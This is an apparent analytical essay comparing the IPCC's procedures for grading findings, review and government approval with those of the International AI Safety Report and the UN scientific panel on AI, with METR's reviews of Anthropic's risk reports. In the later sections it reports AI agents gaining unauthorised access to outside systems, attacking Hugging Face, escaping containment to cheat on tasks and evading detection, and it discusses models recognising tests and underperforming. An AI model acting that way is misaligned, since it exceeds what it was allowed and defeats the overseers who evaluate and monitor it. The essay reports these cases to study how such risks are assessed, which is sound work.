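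The remaining text is accurate but contains little detail. One approved finding is that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, offers lessons about participation, implementation, flexibility and environmental effectiveness. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the finding lists these subjects but no lessons. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council had worried about statements too vague to refute, which governments can produce as easily as authors can.

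In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up post in Resources, Stavins stressed that governments had deleted text from the section but added none. Elsewhere in the summary, however, delegates inserted a paragraph on sustainable development and equity after three days of talks.

### The participants' verdicts

Before the session, co-chair Youba Sokona said in an IPCC press release (2014) that "it is scientific accuracy that decides". Afterwards, the participants disagreed about whether scientific accuracy had decided the outcome.

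David Victor, an international relations expert and one of the report's authors, argued in Science that a few countries could block findings that many scientists, after years of work and review, had agreed were robust. Edenhofer answered "no" when asked whether the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. He would have liked broader agreement, particularly on how past climate policies had performed, but said the summary was firmly based on the science.

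In the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), the co-chairs replied to Stavins with a narrower defence. They wrote that the authors had agreed to the approved text and that the deletions had not affected the Technical Summary or the chapters. Stavins confirmed both points, but later said in an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund that if he had refused to consent, "it would have brought down the house of cards". An author's agreement is weak evidence that a section is fair when the author has to choose at 1 am between a reduced section and no summary.

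In the same article, Christopher Field, who co-chaired Working Group II for AR5, rejected the idea that approval fundamentally distorts summaries. He called the result "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", though he compared some sentences to Christmas trees hung with qualifications. Field and Stavins can both be right, because a summary can be accurate and still omit what ministers most need to know.

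### What governments' approval is worth

Stavins did not want to abolish government approval. He wrote that it gives the IPCC political credibility and forces governments to read the findings and formally accept them. Navroz Dubash and two other mitigation report authors went further in Science, arguing that approval is what distinguishes the IPCC's work from many other technical reports. International reports on AI risk have no equivalent step.

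*Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the approval process, describes the "perceived binding force" of the summaries. Governments generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement in other international forums, especially the UN climate talks. Several governments disliked the 40–70% range, for example, but once they had approved it, they could not easily dismiss it in later negotiations as the opinion of some scientists.

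However, the commitment covers only the text that survives approval. When governments accepted the full mitigation report, Saudi Arabia, supported by India, Malaysia, Egypt and others, recorded "substantial disagreement" with the report's income groups. Anyone who cites the report's chapters in a negotiation can expect the same objection.

Approval therefore works best for findings that governments can accept, and worst for assessments of their own policies. Edenhofer thought the IPCC had to find a way to include such assessments in approved summaries or become less relevant to policy. Stavins preferred to direct readers to the Technical Summary and the chapters' executive summaries, which would keep the content but without the governments' approval.

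### Bargaining over certainty

Delegates also question the grades. The Berlin draft stated with high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, had occurred in the last 40 years. China asked how confidence could be high when the emissions from forestry and land use were so uncertain. An author answered that the grade applied to the overall proportion, which held despite the uncertainty in the individual numbers.

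After further talks, the authors removed the tonnages and changed "more than half" to "about half", but kept the grade. This was a reasonable settlement, since a less precise claim is easier to hold with high confidence, and readers could work out the totals from the sentences that followed. But China had questioned the grade, and the authors responded by changing the finding instead.

In *Uncertainty*, O'Reilly, who had earlier studied the missing West Antarctic estimate, describes calibrated language as a diplomatic tool. The main example is the 2021 online session that approved the AR6 Working Group I summary. Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for calibrated terms and numbers, and often urged deleting the text when the authors could not supply them. O'Reilly interprets this as a way to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings.

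The most prominent exchange was about the opening statement that humans have "unequivocally" warmed the climate. Saudi Arabia objected to the word, which is on neither of the IPCC's scales. India added that confidence in human influence differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. The co-chair Valérie Masson-Delmotte replied that the statement was one of fact, and the authors agreed. Delegates kept the word but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", where the authors considered human influence unequivocal.

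In another objection, the Saudi delegate mistook a share of the warming for a probability, arguing that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". Even if the figure had been a probability, the correct IPCC term would have been "more likely than not".

Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface, instead of stating this as fact. The authors explained that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference, and kept "virtually certain".

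O'Reilly suggests that authors use more confidence terms partly because they expect such questions. They also leave some contentious findings in the chapters or the Technical Summary to avoid a fight. Those findings never come before the meeting, so its records cannot show that they were left out.

### How far a traceable account protects a grade

A traceable account helps most when a delegate challenges a grade. Authors who have written down why they chose "virtually certain" can answer quickly, and the other delegates can check the answer against the chapter. Mastrandrea and Mach gave this as one reason for traceable accounts. A government that wants a different grade then has to dispute the evidence or persuade the authors to change the claim.

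The main safeguard is the rule that the summary must agree with the chapters. It prevents governments from approving a finding that the report contradicts, but it does not prevent them from deleting one, because a summary can omit a finding without contradicting the chapters. In Berlin, the chapters gave the authors' reasons for using income groups, but the figures were still deleted from the summary.

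Authors can also satisfy the rule by changing a chapter to match the approved summary. For AR6 Working Group I, these changes are listed on the IPCC's *Downloads* page. The list revealed the lower confidence in the 5°C limit on climate sensitivity, but it does not record who asked for the change or why.

The same page includes the draft summary that governments received before the session, so outsiders can find the deletions by comparing it with the approved version. A published list of deleted findings, with the chapter sections that support them, would make this comparison unnecessary. The Berlin delegates' refusal to keep even two chapter references suggests that some governments would resist publishing one.

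### The dispute over the AR7 timetable

The IPCC also needs consensus to set its schedule. Governments agreed the timetables for AR5 and AR6 with little difficulty, but have failed to agree one for AR7 at six in-person meetings since 2024. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reports that by the fourth meeting, in Lima in October 2025, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin was calling the debate unprecedented in the IPCC's history.

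Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028, in time for the global stocktake that ends that year. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time. They argue that a slower schedule would ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more researchers from developing countries contribute. In Lima, Kenya called it a "great equaliser". Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the talks for the Quaker UN Office, thought some of the concerns were genuine, but noted that small island states with even less capacity had not raised the same objections about review times.

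Delegates narrowed seven proposals to four at the sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa in October 2026. The dates come from *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
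| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even under the fastest options, only the Working Group I volume would appear before then, though all three volumes would be ready for the climate summit at the end of that year.

Delegates could not choose, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting. They had also failed to agree a budget, which left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called a "serious funding crisis". The session resumed online in December and reached a budget deal. Basu (2026) reported in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that the deal cleared the way for work on all the planned reports. But Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told Le Figaro that the IPCC's announcement was "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue only "under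 very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief).

The dispute has not stopped the drafting, but the volunteer authors do not know when their work will end, and researchers do not know when to submit papers for it. Governments have been authorising the work a year at a time, which Skea described in Lima as the "worst option". In April 2026 he said that publishing all the volumes by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Governments will next discuss the timetable in Singapore, about three months after that deadline.

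## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* does not need governments' approval, so a dispute like the one over the AR7 timetable could not delay it. It covers general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. Governments started it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026.

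The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. It covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out some subjects from the first edition, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to complement the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

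### Who writes the report and who decides

The UK government published the rules for producing the report in February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and content, including wording. Countries and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. The Chair tries to reach consensus within the panel but decides alone if that fails. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

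These procedures formally apply only to the first report and call for an update before any later one. As of October 2025, the only change recorded on the government's page for them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), was a new list of panel members. The second edition's short description of its process is consistent with the 2024 procedures.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers considered the feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". The acknowledgements list 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and about 70 informal reviewers.

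The reviewing companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. No writer lists any of these five as an affiliation, so the companies' direct influence on the text came through review. At least five of the civil society reviewers, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also had someone on the writing team. The IPCC's reviewer lists show a similar overlap.

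The second edition lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is on the list, but the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models, is not. According to the government's list of panel members, they will advise the Chair and promote the findings in their own countries, so they have to criticise the drafts and then publicise the result.

The second edition's table of contents lists no appendix for dissent. Panel members may have agreed, been satisfied by a change of wording, or preferred not to publish a disagreement. Under the 2024 procedures, only panel members have the right to record dissent this way, not writers or senior advisers.

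| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scale for certainty | Defined scales for confidence and likelihood, based on evidence and agreement | None set out in the summary or introduction |
| Account of each grade | Required in the chapter for every key finding | No grades to explain, but each section describes gaps in the evidence |
| Comments and replies | Authors answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the exchange | The 2024 procedures require neither |
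| Review editors | Normally two to four per chapter | None listed; the Secretariat collates the panel's comments |
| Government approval | Line by line, by consensus | None; the Chair decides |
| Interval between reports | Five to seven years | About a year, with two shorter updates in between |

The updates appeared in 2025. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. According to an Australian government page, *Second key update* (2025), it was published on 25 November, about two months before the second edition.

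### "Likely" and "plausible"

Bengio and colleagues often use the IPCC's word "likely", but do not define it in the summary, the introduction or the chapter on capabilities. They use it for at least four different purposes.

| Statement in the 2026 edition | What "likely" expresses |
|---|---|
| AI adoption likely remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America | An estimate of something poorly measured |
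| OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5 | An inference about something the company has not published |
| AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks | A forecast with no date |
| Risk management measures will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents | A near certainty |

The last statement is much more certain than the word suggests, because the same report describes many incidents that have already happened. The third has the fault that the InterAcademy Council found in AR4. It gives no date and doesn't define "a wide range", so almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

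"Plausible" is an even weaker term. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover nearly every outcome, and the report adds that experts disagree on which is most likely. This describes deep uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't give the odds to an official who has to choose between preparing for a plateau and preparing for an acceleration.

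The report also includes a table of what "most experts agree" AI systems can and cannot do. The table's caption does not mention a survey or explain how the writers judged agreement. An IPCC author who rated agreement as high would have to describe the literature behind that rating.

The report comes closest to rating evidence in its introduction, where it says harms from AI-generated media now have "robust empirical evidence", while evidence for some future risks depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The section on AI-generated content says that data on the frequency and severity of these harms are limited. Both statements can be true, because researchers can document that deepfake fraud happens without knowing how common it is. Rating each finding separately would make this distinction clear in the introduction, which more people will read.

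### Scenarios and forecasts

For the second edition, the writers worked with two organisations to describe the uncertainty about future capabilities more specifically. The OECD developed four scenarios for 2030, each with a historical comparison.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need much human help | Aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
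| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can do longer tasks but cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) described an apparent acceleration in AI progress. An acceleration counts against the first two scenarios so far, but Bengio and colleagues had not said how surprising it would be.

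The report gives probabilities in its forecasts. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects.

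In the IPCC's vocabulary, 8% and 20% are both "unlikely", so a single calibrated term could have hidden the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues reported both numbers and said whose they were, as critics of AR4 had wanted the IPCC to do for ice sheets. The conditional figure is also useful because it identifies an event that should make readers revise their expectations.

The Forecasting Research Institute supplied other commissioned forecasts. The experts in its study gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In the median scenario, AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The IPCC created its likelihood scale for statements like these, which have a date and a measurable outcome.

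Some of the report's other numbers are hard to trace. The opening summary of the section on future capabilities says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few pages later, the text says roughly 3,000-fold. The text also gives the current growth rate as about five times a year, which would produce both numbers over different periods:

5³ = 125 over three years

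5⁵ = 3,125 over five years

The report does not explain the difference. Its estimate of how much more efficiently developers will use computing power has a similar problem. It says efficiency will improve by a factor of two to six each year, and that progress at the top of this range could cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. At a factor of six each year, the reduction would reach a factor of 100 in under three years and about 1,300 in four.

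A reviewer may have noticed these discrepancies, as an IPCC reviewer noticed the contradiction in the Himalayan glacier claim. Nobody outside the review process can check, because the report's acknowledgements list the reviewers but not their comments.

### An illustration: grading the loss-of-control finding

Bengio and colleagues give no grade to one of their report's most important findings. They write in the summary that current AI systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks but are improving in relevant areas. They define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

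The wording and grades in the account below are invented to show how a team could have graded this finding under the IPCC's guidance, using the evidence in the 2026 edition.

| Entry | Illustrative traceable account |
|---|---|
| Finding | AI systems released before December 2025 lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control (*medium confidence*) |
| Evidence: medium | The best systems complete half of software tasks that take people just over two hours, and 80% of tasks that take about 25 minutes. Agents lose track of long tasks, and a pop-up advertisement can derail them. They beat people at two-hour AI research tasks but do worse at eight-hour ones |
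| Agreement: high | Most experts agree that these systems cannot carry out projects lasting several days on their own |
| Main assumption | To escape control and stay out of it, a system would have to work independently for a long time |
| Main doubt | Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities |
| Left out | Systems that companies use internally and have not released |
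| Would raise the grade | Independent teams find the same limits using tests that models do not recognise |
| Would lower the grade | Agents reliably complete projects lasting several days, deliberately underperform in tests, or evade monitoring in real use |

The team rates the evidence as medium because several kinds of test support the finding, but only indirectly. No experiment measures the whole capability to cause a loss of control. The tests could also overstate a model's capability, if it has seen the questions during training or if a laboratory task is tidier than real work. In that case the finding is more secure than it looks. The tests could instead understate its capability, if the model recognises a test and holds back or the testers do not find the best way to prompt it.

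The second kind of error matters more here because it could hide a danger. In the section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. Their statement about loss of control has no such qualification. This is the main reason for choosing medium confidence over high, although the guidance would permit either.

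The agreement rating is open to challenge because it relies on the report's own statement about what most experts think, and on the assumption that the relevant ability is working independently for long periods. A reviewer who rejected that assumption could reasonably lower agreement to medium. The team would then have no specific rule to follow in the IPCC's grid of evidence and agreement.

The finding also covers only released systems. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have little information about models that companies use internally. Leaving those models unmentioned would repeat the problem with ice flow in AR4, so the account records the omission, and the summary should mention it beside the finding.

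### What happened after the grade

The team would have had to revisit this account after events in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Testers usually worry about a different problem, that a model will behave better because it recognises a test.

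OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had been communicating and collaborating. This challenges the account's main assumption, since a group of agents might achieve something no single agent could sustain. In September, Bengio told governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide it.

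These incidents do not meet the report's definition of loss of control. In the Claude cases, Anthropic could still search the records and notify the affected organisations. But the illustrative account listed evasion of monitoring among the developments that would lower the grade. A team updating the finding in December 2026 should therefore probably give it low confidence and rewrite the assumption about long independent work. The team should also explain the change, as Judith Curry wanted the IPCC to do when it dropped its West Antarctic estimate.

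### METR's reviews: the same rating for different reasons

AI companies rate the risk from their own models, and outside reviewers have begun to publish their opinions of those ratings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The most recent of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it is 186 pages long and raised the risk rating for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

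Anthropic breaks its argument into numbered claims and gives each its own grade. For example, it calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about. Four lines of evidence support this claim:

- experience with earlier models ("unlikely");
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment ("somewhat unlikely");
- the processes used to train the current models ("somewhat unlikely");
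- tests of the current models' alignment ("unlikely").

Like the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity, the argument combines four uncertain lines of evidence, and it is weaker if they are not independent. If models recognise tests, experience with earlier models and tests of current ones could both be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would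 detect a higher risk.

In its two reviews of another part of the risk reports, on AI systems that could automate research and development, METR also accepted the rating but not the whole argument.

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | Where METR differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | Very low | Agreed | The report's evidence was inadequate; later evidence supported the rating |
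| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Best guess was to agree | Limited capabilities were the main reason |
| November 2026, automated research | Low | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. A survey of how staff used the model had a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the rating because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

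The ratings alone would show agreement in all three cases, but the reasons behind them determine how long each rating should last. A low risk rating based on the model's limited capability may not hold for the next model, while one based on working safeguards can still hold as capability increases. A traceable account would therefore be useful even when everyone agrees on the rating.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

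The October reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can read METR's conclusion but, unlike readers of the AR6 chapter on climate sensitivity, cannot see the examples that influenced it.

METR has tried to show readers such gaps. For its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed information.

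The terms of access have also changed. Anthropic could veto the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions. From 15 October, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. In this respect METR is more independent than the IPCC review editors, whose first two reports in AR6 Working Group I were internal.

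Preparing evidence for a reviewer can be useful even before the reviewer reads it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It found the records of a fourth, from January 2026, while collecting material for METR in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. The January incident happened before the second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, but its writers could not have known about it.

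Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but would not have to trust its judgment on difficult questions. Publication would also let them identify reviewers who are too friendly to a company. Cotra accepts that reviewers will never publish everything. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

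### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC in the Financial Times. The International AI Safety Report already does some of this work. It synthesises published research for governments, makes no policy recommendations and involves nominees from many countries. Following the IPCC more closely would mean adopting its graded findings, open review or government approval, and the objections to doing so do not apply equally to all three.

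The most obvious objection to using IPCC procedures for AI is that they are too slow. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than threefold in a year and nearly 400-fold over a five-year IPCC cycle. Even in the 18 months between the first expert review of AR7's Working Group I volume and its earliest proposed publication date, it would grow about sixfold.

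This is a strong argument against copying the IPCC's calendar and its two long rounds of review, but a much weaker one against defined terms or traceable accounts, which writers can prepare as they draft. Frequent assessment is also possible if reviewers do not start again with each new model. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described periodic assessments of a whole company as "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing single models at public release.

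The literature on AI risk is also thinner than the literature on climate change. The 2024 principles acknowledge that not all sources will be peer reviewed, and ask writers to cite only "high-quality" ones, but do not define the term. The IPCC's summary terms can describe weak evidence, but the AI report deliberately concentrates on the risks that are least understood scientifically. If its writers left low-confidence findings out of the summary, as IPCC authors tend to do, they could remove the subjects governments asked about.

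Careful sourcing is also more important when the literature is thin. A claim in a company's blog post could be repeated in a preprint and then in an international report, and look better supported each time, as the 2035 glacier date did. If a traceable account linked each important claim to the original test, reviewers would have a chance to catch this.

Better procedures for assessing research cannot supply evidence that companies have not published. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that the greater need is for new, concrete evidence. On this view, investigators with access to companies should come before an IPCC for AI. The two could also proceed together, since an assessment that regularly recorded which claims outsiders could not check would show investigators where to look.

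Companies that review the report have a commercial interest in its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic commented on a draft that assessed risks from their products. Excluding them would remove reviewers who know how the systems work and can correct factual mistakes. The IPCC has the same difficulty with oil-exporting governments, and it publishes their comments on drafts under their names. Publishing company comments after each edition would let outsiders see whether a company had tried to soften a finding, and how the writers responded. Companies might then write more guarded comments, but they already have reasons to be guarded, and the public currently has no way to judge their influence.

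Government approval would be the hardest part to transfer. It would give ministers a stake in findings that they can now praise at a summit and then ignore. It would also let any country with a large AI industry block a sentence about that industry, as countries in Berlin blocked figures on emissions by income group. The second edition appeared even though the panel had no US nominee. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, a government that objected to the report could have blocked parts of it.

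## The UN scientific panel on AI

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs a newer body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's reports do not need government approval. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, does not grade its findings or describe any outside review.

### How the panel works

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the panel's *FAQ*, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country has more than two members. Members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and assess only non-military AI.

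The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI policy with researchers, companies and civil society. Each year the panel presents the Dialogue with a report on the evidence, but it does not recommend policies. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio said at the launch that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and he gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example.

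This separation protects the panel's findings from the kind of bargaining seen in Berlin, but governments still set the deadline. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July, only four months after the panel's first meeting. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

### Broad consensus and a list of gaps

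The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the content of its preliminary report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on". These descriptions differ because the panel's wording allows members to reject some findings. A reader cannot tell whether any member did, or which findings they rejected.

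Ressa also said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim. Critics of AR4 described a similar process in its treatment of West Antarctica. The panel is mandated to document disagreements as well as consensus, but it does not show how its members divided on any finding.

The panel is more open about gaps in the research. Its last chapter lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

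- whether productivity gains on individual tasks add up across the economy;
- effects on jobs;
- the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons;
- environmental costs;
- the global supply chain for AI;
- the effectiveness of governance measures;
- effects on individuals, culture and society.

However, the panel lists topics rather than findings, and calls them examples. Readers still have to guess how sure the panel is of any particular statement, whether or not its subject is on the list.

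Bengio told reporters that the report strongly emphasises uncertainty about future AI progress, which could stall or accelerate. However, its section on possible trajectories describes a single path, from early AI agents to networks of agents and eventually to systems that improve themselves. The panel gives no dates or probabilities for these stages and no alternative in which progress stalls.

### No grades and no published review

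The panel does not define a scale for certainty. It writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean almost any probability above zero.

In describing how it prepared the report, the panel mentions one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, all among its own members. It calls the result a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". The report names its donors and support staff but no outside reviewers, and contains no review comments or replies.

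The panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure that would require any of these. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains part of the reason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its rules and working methods. The FAQ says only that members may consult outside experts informally.

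Outside reviewers might have noticed that several statements change between one part of the report and another.

| Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|
| Automated chemistry labs have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold | They have increased data throughput more than tenfold |
| Over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945 | About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 |
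| Deepfakes have heavily influenced elections in documented cases | Some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference, but others disagree |
| In a survey's median forecast, AI adds about 1.2% a year to US productivity by 2030 | A footnote gives 1.2% as productivity growth, without attributing it to AI |

The first difference matters because a lab that collects ten times as much data will not necessarily discover useful materials ten times as fast. The stronger claim is in the executive summary, which more people will read. The IPCC asks its reviewers to look for such mismatches.

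### One finding: AI and young workers

The panel reports that US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen "roughly 15% relative employment declines". Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments.

Readers can look up the two 2025 papers behind these figures. The report also warns that most economic evidence comes from advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and that companies sometimes exaggerate the role of AI in layoffs.

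But the panel does not say what the 15% decline is relative to, how uncertain it is, which periods the studies cover, or how old the Danish workers were. If the Danish figure covers workers of all ages, it could hide a fall among the youngest, and the contrast might have little to do with institutions. The two countries could also differ in their mix of industries or in how quickly companies adopted AI. The panel does not discuss these explanations.

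Twenty-seven pages later, the panel writes in its list of gaps that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects". This judgment is reasonable, but someone who reads only the earlier page will not see it.

Bengio was more informative at the launch. He said that the effect was stronger among young people but still small, and did not seem to make much difference to the labour market as a whole. He also said that such studies take one or two years, while AI keeps improving, and that disagreements among economists typically arise because they expect different progress in AI. The panel's report contains evidence against this last point. According to a footnote, most of the disagreement in a large survey of experts remained within each scenario for AI progress and concerned how labour markets would absorb the technology.

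An IPCC team would probably divide the panel's finding into two and grade each part. The team could grade the fall in employment among young US workers using the US data. The explanation about institutions would have only limited evidence, because it depends on comparing two studies. If researchers also disagreed about it, the team could use only the summary terms. A minister reading a short traceable account would then see that the decline has better support than the explanation.

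### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreement. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

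They made five proposals:

1. Publish a method that explains how the panel assesses evidence, chooses priorities and makes decisions when members disagree.
2. Publish meeting summaries, submitted evidence and replies to expert feedback.
3. Present competing scientific views and use calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty.
4. Publish members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and set up a conflict-of-interest committee.
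5. Pool the panel's funding and separate its scientific work from the UN technology office that coordinates its secretariat.

The panel could carry out the first three itself, while the other two depend on governments and the UN. The second and third are closest to the IPCC's practice of answering review comments and grading findings. Publishing records of deliberation would go further than the IPCC does, and members might speak less freely if they expected the public to read what they said.

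Some of the criticism is less convincing. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports, but the FAQ says the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the report says the panel had full discretion over its content. Another criticism is that the evidence on AI capabilities is largely "developer-produced and developer-adjacent", with the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete given as an example. That estimate comes from METR, which does not develop models. However, the panel warns about relying on developers' safety tests, so it should explain how it accounts for the source of its evidence.

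In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the definition of AI that the 40 experts agreed on. The definition describes machines that perceive, learn and act, but does not mention the people who design and train them. Salvaggio argues that this omission makes it harder to hold those people accountable. A published record of the drafting would show whether any member raised the same objection.

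### The case for a fast first report

The co-chairs defended the report's speed at the launch. Ressa said that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. Governments were about to meet in Geneva, and the panel wanted them to start from the same facts. The UN University policy brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* supports faster reporting for fields such as AI.

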